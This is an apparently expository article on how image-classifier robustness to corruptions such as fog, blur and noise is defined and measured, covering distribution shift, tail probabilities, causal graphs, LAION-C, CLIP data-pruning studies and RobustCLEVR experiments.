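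Other researchers distinguish corruption from shift differently. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) lists blur, noise and compression quality among the changes that make a test distribution differ from a training distribution, and models such shifts as interventions. An intervention in this sense need not be deliberate and can be a mismatch between carefully controlled training data and the data a system receives in use. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) likewise treats data collected under an intervention as shifted. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) represents a corruption as a function h applied to a clean image x, with P(X) ≠ P(h(X)) and an unchanged label. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the relation between input and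 label stays the same.

Much of this disagreement is about the reference distribution. Fog is a shift relative to a training set of clear photographs, but a rare draw relative to a year of weather on the same road. A soft intervention that makes fog common changes the distribution of the test images under both descriptions, but Drenkow and colleagues treat the intervention as a way of testing, not as a claim that the climate has changed. Their vocabulary is more useful to someone who needs to know how often a failure will occur, because it separates the real frequency of fog from its frequency in the test.

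Drenkow and Unberath also tested whether rare corruptions in the training data make a network robust to them. They trained six methods that divide a picture into objects without labels, once on 50,000 clean scenes and once on 50,000 scenes in which each type of corruption had a 1% chance of appearing. They report that the second training set generally reduced robustness for every method but one. The evidence for this is weak. Scores measure the overlap between predicted and true object outlines. The score of one method, IODINE, fell from 0.63 to 0.27 on blurred images, but it also fell from 0.65 to 0.29 on clean ones, even though more than nine in ten training scenes were clean. Differences between training runs, which were large in the study's other experiments, could explain this drop. For another method, SPAIR, the average score over the seven corruptions in the results rose from 0.48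 to 0.55. The experiment does show that a corruption can belong to the training distribution and still greatly reduce performance.

### Snow in one image out of a hundred

Suppose snow appears in 1% of a camera's images, and a classifier is right on 95% of the images without snow and 55% of those with it. As in the earlier fog example, its overall accuracy is 94.6%, only 0.4 points lower than it would be if snow did no harm. With a test set of 10,000 images, the standard error of the overall accuracy is about 0.2 points, so a developer could easily mistake the drop for random variation.

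The average also gives developers little reason to fix the problem. Raising accuracy in snow from 55% to 95% would add 0.4 points to the overall figure, while raising accuracy without snow from 95% to 96% would add 0.99 points.

A soft intervention that puts snow in half the images changes the calculation to

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 55% = 75%.

The 55% estimate for snow also becomes more precise. Its standard error falls from 5 points with the ordinary test set's 100 or so snowy images to 0.7 points with 5,000. The 75% depends on the share of snow that the tester chose, so it is not a forecast of how the camera will perform.

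The calculation assumes that snow itself causes the whole loss. Natural snow often coincides with weak winter light, and an intervention that makes snow common at all times of year would break that link. If the light caused half of the 40-point loss, accuracy under the soft intervention would be about 85% instead of 75%.

### Choosing the threshold

Drenkow and colleagues give no value for δ and no rule for choosing one. They study rare conditions because a training set is unlikely to contain them, so one possible rule is to set δ at the probability below which a training set has at least an even chance of missing a condition. For n images, this threshold is about 0.69/n, or 7 in 100,000 for 10,000 images and 7 in ten billion for a billion. But under this rule, collecting more images could stop snow from counting as a corruption, even if snow remained equally common. That would undo the separation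 between population and sample that the model depends on.

Developers could instead choose δ to suit the application. For a road camera, a developer might count as a corruption any condition that occurs on less than one day a year, or about 0.3% of the time. The threshold then depends on the developer's judgement about the road, and another developer could reasonably choose a different threshold for the same camera.

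The choice of region has a similar effect. Suppose a company has 90% of its cameras in Florida, where one image in 100,000 shows snow, and 10% in Norway, where one in five does. Snow appears in about 2% of all its images. With δ = 1%, snow is a corruption for the Florida cameras but not for the company as a whole, even though the network makes the same mistakes on the same pictures in both cases. One therefore cannot use the definition to classify a picture without first specifying the image-generating process. Drenkow and colleagues accept this, but in the studies they reviewed, researchers seldom checked whether the simulated corruptions matched conditions in the tail.

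The assumed process can also affect which method looks more robust. RobustCLEVR compared two methods, GNM and SPAIR, and GNM outlined objects better on images with digitally altered brightness curves (a score of 0.52 against 0.31). In that test each corruption occurred independently, and severe cases were rare. In a second test, where each corruption's severity depended on the one before it, SPAIR did slightly better (0.59 against 0.56). The second test also added clouds and blur to the same images, so the dependence alone may not explain the reversal.

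### Probability and density

The threshold does not work when applied directly to images. Almost any particular combination of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image is extremely improbable, whether the day was clear or foggy. Comparing probability densities instead of probabilities does not help. For independent Gaussian noise, density is highest at zero noise, but real noise is almost never close to zero in every pixel at once, and its density is typically lower by a factor of about e^75,000. A low threshold on density would therefore count ordinary photographs as rare and accept a perfectly noiseless one that no camera would produce.

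Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, identified a more basic problem. They studied programs that flag unusual data by their low density, and they showed that the result depends on the coordinates. If an invertible function f converts x into other units, then

p_f(X)(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

The density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for a strictly positive density on a convex space, a suitable f can give every point almost any density without losing information about the data.

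The difficulty remains when we move from pixels to imaging factors such as fog. Let β be the fog's density per metre, and let V = 3/β be the distance at which 5% of an object's light still reaches the camera. Suppose β follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.004.

| Condition | β | V | Density of β | Density of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.001 | 3,000 m | 195 | 0.00006 |
| Foggy | 0.02 | 150 m | 1.7 | 0.00022 |

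The clear condition has about 116 times the probability density of the foggy one when measured by β, but the foggy condition has about 3.5 times the density of the clear one when measured by V. A threshold on density would therefore make fog the unusual condition under β and clear air the unusual condition under V, even though the weather is the same.

The probability of a range does not have this problem. The chance that V is below 150 metres is 0.67%, and so is the chance that β is above 0.02. Le Lan and Dinh note that such probabilities stay the same under invertible changes of units but require someone to decide how to divide up the possibilities. That decision can make any outcome look rare. The chance that V lies between 3,000 and 3,001 metres is about 0.006%, much lower than the chance of dense fog, even though the air is clear at that visibility.

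To be usable, the tail definition would therefore have to define its threshold by specific ranges of named factors, such as "visibility below 150 metres". For the sensor, these factors would have to be settings such as exposure time. The 2021 model uses S for both the camera's properties and the step that turns the scene into a picture, and a recorded picture has the same problem as X.

The number of factors also affects which images count as corruptions. If ten independent factors each take their most common value half the time, all ten do so together in only 0.1% of images. A threshold of 1% on the joint probability would then classify even the most ordinary picture as a corruption. Setting a threshold on each factor separately avoids this, but with 20 independent factors, each with a tail of 2%, about a third of all images are in at least one tail.

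Le Lan and Dinh point out that even slight Gaussian noise gives every possible array of pixels a non-zero density. A process with such noise could therefore produce any image, so no image would be out-of-distribution (OOD) in the sense of lying outside the process's support. The OOD label has a clear meaning only when applied to concepts and factors.

### Rare conditions and harmful conditions

Some rare outcomes improve the picture, such as an exceptionally clear day (a rare value of E_A) or a nearly perfect lens (a rare value of S). Damage can also come from common conditions. Night takes up about half of the year, and most photographs on the web have gone through JPEG compression. If ordinary night scenes and moderate compression lower a network's accuracy, the tail definition excludes those losses, though a developer would still want to know about them.

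Later work by the same researchers partly closes this gap. In RobustCLEVR, the severity γ of a corruption c has to reduce the similarity m between the clean image x and the corrupted one:

if γᵢ > γⱼ, then m(x, c(x; γᵢ)) < m(x, c(x; γⱼ)), and c(x; 0) = x.

In some of its test sets, γ follows a half-normal distribution, which makes mild damage common and severe damage rare. In their work on causal audits, Drenkow and colleagues no longer need the tail of a distribution, and instead compare each factor with a nominal value, such as a normal exposure.

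Measured image quality is a poor substitute for knowing the factors. In *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, Drenkow and Unberath (2025) scored the ImageNet-C images with four automatic quality measures that need no clean original, then tried to predict from each score whether a network would classify the image correctly. The area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, was between 0.48 and 0.60 for three networks. Measures that used another trained classifier did better, at 0.71 or above. A threshold on general image quality would therefore miss many of the images on which networks fail.

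### The parallel in medical imaging

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses the term acquisition shift for a change in how an image X depends on the patient's true anatomy Z, for example because a hospital uses a different scanner or protocol. The paper distinguishes this from changes in the patients, in how common a disease is, in how the disease appears in the body, and in how people annotate the images. In these terms, an occasional scan blurred by a patient's movement is a rare outcome at one hospital, while a permanently less sharp scanner at another is an acquisition shift, even though the resulting images may look alike.

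These changes often occur together. In one example from Castro and colleagues, researchers train a prostate cancer model on sharp scans of mostly younger patients, then use it in clinics with weaker scanners and older patients. If the training data combine such sources, a model could learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports a real fall in performance at new sites. The share of malignant cases was 46% in the original hospital's test data, 26% at a second hospital and over 99% in a third dataset. The fall in performance alone is not enough to determine how much was due to the images.

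Castro and colleagues also describe how poor images can be missing from a training set without being rare in the population. If staff discard scans with noise, low contrast or artefacts, the training distribution is P(X, Y | selected), while the population distribution is P(X, Y). Fog could be common on a road but absent from the data because annotators rejected foggy pictures. If selection depends only on the image, the correct relation between image and label, P(Y | X), is the same in both distributions. But the network learns mainly from good images, so it may approximate that relation badly on poor ones. The tail definition does not cover this case, because the condition is common in the population.

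### Fog in the scene and fog added afterwards

The intervention do(E_A = fog) sets the weather before anything else happens. Besides the exposure change described earlier, drivers switch on their headlights, fewer pedestrians go out, and the compression software receives a less detailed picture. A program that adds fog to a finished photograph taken on a clear day changes none of these.

The 2021 review describes synthetic corruptions as direct interventions on the corresponding variable, which would make added fog an intervention on E_A. A 2025 paper by Drenkow and Unberath, two of the same group, gives a more accurate graph of the ImageNet-C process. In this graph, the corrupted image X is caused by the clean image X₀, the type of corruption and its severity. The type and severity replace lighting, weather and camera settings. Fog in ImageNet-C is thus applied to a finished picture, like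 a filter.

Adding fog to an image lowers its contrast while holding everything else fixed, which is reasonable for testing how a network responds to low contrast. A test of how a system will perform on foggy roads also needs to include the changes in the scene and the camera that accompany real fog, which could make the task easier or harder. RobustCLEVR has a similar limitation because its program applies the corruptions late in the rendering process, and they do not depend on the objects in the scene.

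A counterfactual image lies between these two options, showing what a particular photograph would have looked like in different weather. To produce one with a structural causal model, one infers the random terms that produced the photograph, sets the weather to fog, and reruns the equations with the same random terms. The sign and the street keep their individual features, while the exposure and anything else that depends on the weather can change. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses a trained model of this kind to generate test images, with hidden variables that represent part of the image's random term. Errors in the learned equations or the assumed graph can make such images unreliable.

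### Whether the image causes the label

In the 2021 model, an arrow runs from the image to the label, as if an annotator had looked at the finished image and labeled it. Drenkow and Unberath (2025) make the same assumption and add that an ideal annotator could always determine the label from the image. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020) draw the arrow the other way in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*. In their graph, the object's class Y, the factors M that someone could manipulate and the remaining causes Z produce the image. A valid perturbation is an intervention on M that leaves Y and Z unchanged, so it cannot change the correct label. Such perturbations need not be rare, and they include adversarial attacks as a special case.

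Castro and colleagues offer a test to decide between the two directions. If editing the image before it was labeled could have changed the label, the image causes the label. Such an edit might change a doctor's diagnosis of a skin lesion from a photograph, but it would not change a laboratory's finding from a tissue sample. Some labels have mixed origins, such as a radiologist's report that draws on blood tests as well as the scan.

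The direction matters when a corruption hides the object. Suppose 100 photographs are taken of stop signs in dense fog, and the fog completely hides the sign in 30 of them. A classifier identifies 60 of the 70 visible signs and answers "no sign" for the 30 hidden ones. If annotators label the photographs by eye, they also write "no sign" for those 30, and the classifier is right 90% of the time. If the labels come from the road authority's map, it is right 60% of the time.

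The 90% is a fairer measure of how well the classifier recognizes what is in the picture, but the 60% matters more for safety, because a driver has to stop at the sign whether or not the camera can see it. The 2021 model can express both figures, since it contains the sign itself, C, as well as the label, Y. A tester can compare the network's prediction with either one but has to state which.

Simulated benchmarks usually give a corrupted image the label of the clean photograph. This works while the object remains recognisable. At high severities, some images may be too corrupted for anyone to identify the object. Errors on these images add to the robustness gap, even though a better network could avoid them only by guessing.

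Reversing the arrow for every task would cause a different problem. If the object causes the image and the label records the object, the label stays "stop sign" even when an attacker replaces the whole picture of a stop sign with a picture of a cat, so a classifier that answers "cat" would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues exclude complete replacement by limiting valid perturbations to interventions on M, after which the original object still helps to produce the image.

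The causal direction also affects what a model can learn from unlabelled images. Castro and colleagues argue that if the image causes the label, the distribution of images contains no information about the rule that turns an image into a label. In principle, more unlabelled photographs of fog would then not reveal how annotators label foggy signs. If the object causes the image, unlabelled photographs can help, because pictures of the same kind of object may form groups. Castro and colleagues allow that unlabelled data can have practical benefits even when the image causes the label, such as making an imperfect model's predictions less variable. ImageNet is an example of this case, because people labelled its photographs by looking at them. The low mCE of DINOv3, which learned its features without labels, suggests that the benefits can be large.

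## Whether corruptions are rare or absent in the training data

A network that performs well on corrupted images may be robust to unfamiliar degradation, or its training data may have contained many images with the same degradation. The second explanation is a serious possibility for DINOv3 and CLIP because they were trained on web images. Calling a corruption out-of-distribution (OOD) without naming the reference distribution merges three cases.

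### Impossible, missing and rare

Let p be the probability of a corruption in the population distribution and n the number of training images.

- **Impossible:** p = 0, so no amount of data from this process will contain an example. A fixed road camera, for instance, never produces a street scene assembled from hundreds of tiny photographs of other things.
- **Missing:** p is above zero, but the training sample happens to contain no example.
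- **Rare:** p is above zero, and the training sample contains a few examples.

As with snow in Florida, the size of the sample helps to decide whether a possible corruption is missing or rare. For independent draws, the expected number of examples is np, and the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

Suppose dense fog appears in one image in a million. A set of 1.28 million images, the size of ImageNet's training set, contains at least one example with probability 0.72. A set of 400 million, roughly the size of the public web collection LAION-400M, contains about 400. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, went as far as 100 billion images with captions. The expected number of examples at each size is:

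| Frequency of the corruption | 1.28 million images | 400 million images | 100 billion images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 128 | 40,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1.28 | 400 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.013 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 10 |

A corruption that occurs in one in 100 million images has a 99% chance of being absent from the smallest training set and a 98% chance of appearing at least once in the middle one. The difference comes only from the size of the sets, since the weather and the cameras are the same for both.

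A corruption can also appear in the training data but be missing for some classes of object. If 400 foggy images are spread at random across 1,000 classes, about two thirds of the classes will have no foggy example. To recognise those objects in fog, a network has to combine what it learned about fog from other classes with what it learned about the objects from clear images.

Images in real datasets are not independent draws, because the web holds many copies of the same photograph. A set of 400 foggy images may therefore show far fewer than 400 scenes. Filtering can also remove a rare condition entirely. In the 100-billion-image study, filtering for quality with CLIP reduced the cultural diversity of the data, and the loss persisted at the largest scale. A similar filter might discard badly degraded photographs, although the study measured regional content, not blur or fog.

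### LAION-C and the case against ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, ruled out training on the test images, but training data could still contain blur or noise from other sources. ImageNet's photographs came from the web, so some JPEG compression was probably always present in them.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that web-scale training has made the problem much worse. Blur, noise and compression artefacts are common in LAION, so they hold that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer OOD relative to it. A high score could then reflect exposure to the test corruptions instead of an ability to generalise. As a replacement, they apply six artificial distortions at five levels to ImageNet validation images from 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair:

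- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a small photograph of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the picture sideways and displaces the colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short coloured strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

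None of these is a natural corruption, which Li and colleagues accept in order to make the distortions novel. They aim for distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, but this doesn't rule out their appearing there. Photomosaics and glitch effects are established styles, and the code for the glitched images draws on a public program for making them. Some of the six may therefore be rare in LAION rather than absent.

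The paper offers three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is more out-of-distribution than ImageNet-C. First, searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions easily turned up similar images. This shows that LAION contains such corruptions, but does not measure their frequency or typical strength.

The second kind of evidence is how difficult the distortions are for models. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, whose average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C but fell much more steeply on LAION-C. However, they had picked distortions that challenged the models and tuned the strongest level until either people or a standard vision transformer did no better than chance, so LAION-C would have been hard whether or not its distortions were new. Unfamiliar distortions can also be easy. One CLIP-trained network classified 98.6% of the checkerboard images correctly.

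A fine-tuning experiment better separates difficulty from unfamiliarity. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network trained on LAION, using over 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions, to check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify them. At the strongest level, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0% on vertical lines, but only from 14.7% to 47.7% on mosaics. Lack of exposure therefore probably explained most of the original loss on vertical lines. The heaviest mosaics stayed hard even after fine-tuning, so a low score alone cannot prove that a distortion is OOD. The results for geometric shapes are less usable because the paper gives two conflicting averages for accuracy before fine-tuning, 64.4% in one table and about 12% in another.

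The third kind of evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using a neural network's internal features. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Two sets with the same average and covariance have a distance of zero. Using features from a CLIP-trained network, Li and colleagues measured about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C and about 70 between LAION and LAION-C.

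This supports the claim that LAION-C looks less like a typical LAION image, but a few rare examples in the training set barely change FID. Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 in both fog-free training images and foggy photographs, but averages 0 in the former and 5 in the latter. The FID between the foggy photographs and the training set is 25 if the training set has no fog, and 24.99995 if one training image in a million is foggy. FID therefore cannot distinguish a missing corruption from a rare one. It also reflects differences in content, since photographs of ImageNet's objects would differ from the average web image even without corruption.

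### People and networks on distorted images

According to Li and colleagues, experiments in 2018 and 2019 found that people recognized distorted images much better than the best networks did, and a 2021 comparison found a narrower gap. To make the comparison on LAION-C, they tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory, in 11,400 trials overall. Each person saw an image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, with a cash bonus for good results. The practice images had different distortions so that participants could not get used to those in the test.

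These are the accuracies, averaged over the five levels, for people and for EVA-G, the network with the highest overall score:

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
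| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best human observers. EVA-G leads overall because of its results on the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. On the other three, the best person did better, though sometimes only slightly. Each participant saw only two distortions, with 300 images of each, so the "best person" in the bottom row combines several people. At that sample size, the standard error is nearly 3 points, so the difference on vertical lines could easily be due to chance.

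Networks seem to reach these scores in a different way from people. Stickers hide between 66% and 92% of the object on average, depending on the level, and Li and colleagues think that the networks use what remains of the background. They also measured error consistency, which compares how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e).

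Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree by chance on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. On LAION-C, κ between people and networks was at most about 0.45.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other, and LAION-C has only one human answer per image. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison using an older dataset with four people's answers for each of 65 distortion conditions. People's mistakes were more similar to each other's than to any model's, which supports the idea that people and models use different strategies. People were also often more accurate than the models under strong blur, so the LAION-C result does not hold for every natural corruption.

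Xu and colleagues use "OOD" in yet another sense. People have no finite training set, so the study scores a condition by how far it lowers human accuracy. It converts each accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), and computes

Δ = (average logit on distorted images − average logit on undistorted images)/s,

where s is the standard deviation on undistorted images. This puts blur and noise on a common scale of difficulty, which the usual severity levels fail to do. But it does not measure novelty. Very dim light is a familiar part of human life and would still get a large negative score.

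Recognising an object despite a distortion is also different from recognising the distortion. In *DistortBench* (2026), vision-language models identified the over-smoothing left by noise removal 26.2% of the time on average, compared with 83.3% for people. People did badly on some other distortions, identifying white noise 37.5% of the time. The human figures are rough because the test had 256 images for 27 distortions, about nine each.

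### Removing familiar images from CLIP's training data

The most direct way to measure the effect of exposure to corruptions is to remove corrupted images from the training data, retrain the network and see how much accuracy it loses. Two studies did this for CLIP, but they removed drawings, paintings and other artistic renditions instead of corrupted images.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) started from a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images. It measured how similar two images were by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with a near-copy there, so exposure and accuracy were clearly correlated.

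The researchers then found each test sketch's closest match in ImageNet and removed every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that match. This took out 8.3 million images and lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. Networks trained on ImageNet with similar accuracy on ordinary images would be expected to reach only about 14%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches could not explain most of CLIP's advantage.

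The experiment left many other drawings in the data, however. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, the filter removed similar sketches of dogs but could keep sketches of cats. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that at least 6.4% of a similarly pruned training set still consisted of renditions. For the new study, they labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate natural images from renditions, and built training sets of 57 million images with different mixtures:

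| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions lost more than half of its accuracy on them and almost none on natural images. The relative loss was similar for training sets of between 4 and 57 million images, so more natural images did not make up for the missing style. However, networks trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

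The 17.8% may overstate what CLIP can do without exposure. The classifier that selected natural images had a precision of 95 to 98%, so between one and three million of the 57 million images may not have been natural. As calculated at the start of this section, even a very precise filter leaves some examples of a rare style in a set this large.

This is strong evidence that familiarity with a style matters, but not that familiarity explains CLIP's results on ImageNet-C. An equivalent test would involve removing all noticeably blurred, noisy and foggy photographs from the training data. These would be harder to remove than drawings because corruptions vary continuously, so someone would have to decide how much blur makes an image blurred. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their findings to hold for other domains, but they also expect that some domains will be hard to characterise well enough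 to train a classifier.

### Five hundred examples of each corruption

RobustCLEVR instead adds rare corruptions to clean training data. In the experiment described earlier, the 1% chance of each corruption gave about 500 examples of each. Drenkow and Unberath reported generally lower robustness for all six object-separating methods except SPACE.

The published overlap scores allow a closer look. The test corruptions below follow the same distribution as those in training. The last column comes from *ClevrTex* (2021), which trained the same methods three times each on clean scenes and reported the standard deviation of their scores:

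| Method | Clean images, without → with corruptions in training | Average over seven corruptions, without → with | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IODINE | 0.647 → 0.288 | 0.437 → 0.239 | 0.18 |
| eMORL | 0.411 → 0.197 | 0.311 → 0.173 | 0.23 |
| SPACE | 0.123 → 0.732 | 0.123 → 0.517 | 0.13 |
| GENESISv2 | 0.225 → 0.194 | 0.191 → 0.175 | 0.01 |
| GNM | 0.550 → 0.543 | 0.384 → 0.360 | 0.04 |
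| SPAIR | 0.716 → 0.708 | 0.484 → 0.547 | 0.04 |

Like IODINE's drop, the large changes for eMORL and SPACE appear on clean images too, so they are not specific to robustness. Without corruptions in training, SPACE scored exactly 0.123 in every condition, which looks like a failed run. In Drenkow and Unberath's other experiments, the best of three SPACE models trained on clean scenes scored about 0.51. According to *ClevrTex*, SPACE and methods such as IODINE and eMORL occasionally fail to assign objects to separate components, and their results then vary widely between runs. Drenkow and Unberath trained only one model per method and condition in this experiment, so they cannot tell an effect of the corruptions from an unlucky training run.

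IODINE's results have a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.25. Its drop of 0.36 on clean images is about 1.4 times that, which is too small to attribute to the corruptions.

SPAIR and GNM are more informative because their scores on clean images barely changed. When the training data included corruptions, SPAIR improved from 0.290 to 0.624 on images with altered brightness curves and from 0.475 to 0.578 on cloudy images, but gained almost nothing on motion blur or lens distortion. GNM fell from 0.493 to 0.367 on images with altered brightness curves. These results fit Drenkow and Unberath's more cautious statement that corruptions in the training distribution do not guarantee robustness, but not a general claim that such corruptions reduce robustness.

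Drenkow and Unberath offer three possible explanations for the poorer results. Corrupted scenes may carry less information about the objects, they replace clean scenes, and the methods learn partly by reproducing their input, which may lead them to reproduce the corruption too. The loss of clean scenes is unlikely to matter much, since about 92% of them remained. Learning by reproduction is a more plausible cause, but ordinary classifiers do not learn this way, and adding many strongly altered images to their training data often makes them more robust.

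The severity of the examples may also matter. If severity followed the half-normal distribution that RobustCLEVR uses elsewhere, only about 23 of the 500 examples of a corruption would be severe, meaning more than two standard deviations from zero. That is about one training scene in 2,000.

### How much exposure explains

A single example in the training data does little by itself. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that models were much less accurate on concepts that never appeared in their training data, and that each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. Going from 10 examples to 100 would help about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. How often a corruption appeared in training, and whether it appeared with the relevant objects, matter more than whether it appeared at all.

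The study of 100 billion images supports the same conclusion. Telugu makes up less than 0.04% of the web, so 10 billion examples could still include up to 4 million in Telugu. Yet performance in Telugu improved greatly when the training set grew to 100 billion, while the error on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%. Raising the share of Telugu and six other uncommon languages to 1% each also improved results for such languages, with little harm to the common ones. A condition can therefore appear many times in the training data and still be too rare for a network to learn well. However, both studies concern objects and languages, and a network might need fewer examples to cope with fog, which looks similar over many objects.

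Training on web images has not made networks robust to every common corruption. Wang and colleagues found in their survey that corruption robustness does not necessarily increase with the size of the training set. Saxena and colleagues found that the vision-language models they tested still did badly on resampled images, although enlarged low-resolution pictures are common online.

Exposure to corrupted photographs in training probably accounts for part of the improvement on ImageNet-C since 2019, but nobody will know how much until someone retrains a web-scale network without them. Until then, a low mCE is evidence that a network copes with these 15 corruptions and weak evidence that it would cope with a new one. For a camera on a foggy road, accuracy in fog is just as valuable if it comes from having seen fog before. A larger training set also doesn't change how common fog is on that road,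 so fog's status as a corruption under the tail definition stays the same.

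## Estimating how much each cause of corruption lowers accuracy

ImageNet-C adds one corruption at a time, but real photographs often contain several that share a cause, like the blur and noise in the dusk photograph. To decide what to fix first, an engineer needs to know how much each cause lowers accuracy when the others are present. Tests of single corruptions may not show this, because two corruptions together can lower accuracy by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

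### Single corruptions and chains in RobustCLEVR

Drenkow and Unberath criticize standard tests because they treat corruptions as independent and use a few fixed severity levels that all count equally. They varied these assumptions in three experiments with RobustCLEVR. Each experiment used 10,000 scenes and the same six object-outlining methods as before, this time trained only on clean scenes. They trained each method three times and published the scores from the run that did best on clean scenes, so the scores are closer to each method's best performance than to its typical performance.

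The experiments differed in how the program chose the corruptions:

- Independent, uniform: each picture has one corruption, and every severity within a range is equally likely.
- Independent, long-tailed: each picture has one corruption, and its severity follows a half-normal distribution.
- Chained: the program adds seven corruptions to the same scene in a fixed order, and the settings of each depend on the one before.

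Switching from uniform to long-tailed severities changed the scores, but for each of the seven corruptions, the best method stayed the same. SPAIR's overlap score fell from 0.40 to 0.24 under lens distortion and rose from 0.25 to 0.31 under altered brightness curves. Drenkow and Unberath attribute such changes to the long tail, but the average strength of the corruptions also changed. For example, the average setting for lens distortion rose from 0.05 to about 0.24. For all seven corruptions, SPAIR's score moved in the opposite direction to the average strength.

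The chain had a larger effect on comparisons between methods. These are the scores of GNM and SPAIR with uniform severities. In the chained columns, each row includes all the corruptions above it:

| Corruption | GNM, alone | SPAIR, alone | GNM, chained | SPAIR, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Brightness curve | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
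| Lens distortion | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Motion blur | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Defocus | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Noise | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

Averaged over the seven single corruptions, SPAIR beats GNM by 0.55 to 0.48, but at the end of the chain GNM leads by 0.45 to 0.37. Most of this reversal occurs because SPAIR does badly when the brightness curve changes, and every later picture in the chain contains that change. This weakness was already visible in the single-corruption results, but their average did not show how much it would matter when corruptions were combined. When severities in the chain were long-tailed, the two methods tied at 0.47.

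Drenkow and Unberath chose the chain's equations to produce varied pictures and do not claim that they match real mechanisms. Unlike with a real camera, heavy clouds always come with the mildest blur, and a strong change in brightness limits the lens distortion. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking can depend on how corruptions combine, but it does not show which method would do better outdoors.

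### From a causal graph to an estimate

Drenkow and colleagues designed their causality-driven audit to separate the effects of several causes in the same set of photographs. An auditor needs labelled photographs, a record of how each was taken, and a causal graph, but not control over the camera.

Suppose a camera photographs 1,000 street scenes, half of them dark. It uses a high ISO setting in 90% of the dark scenes and 10% of the bright ones:

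| Light | ISO | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Low | 450 | 90% |
| Bright | High | 50 | 85% |
| Dark | Low | 50 | 70% |
| Dark | High | 450 | 65% |

The auditor first draws the graph, with arrows from light to ISO and from both to the image. Arrows also run from the image to the network's prediction ŷ and to the label y. Together, ŷ and y determine M, which is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise.

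Next comes the quantity to estimate, the average causal effect (ACE) of changing a factor V from v to v′:

ACE(V: v → v′) = E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)].

Because M records whether the prediction is right, the ACE is a change in accuracy. Drenkow and colleagues call a network robust to a factor if the ACE is close to zero when the factor moves from its normal value to one that degrades the image.

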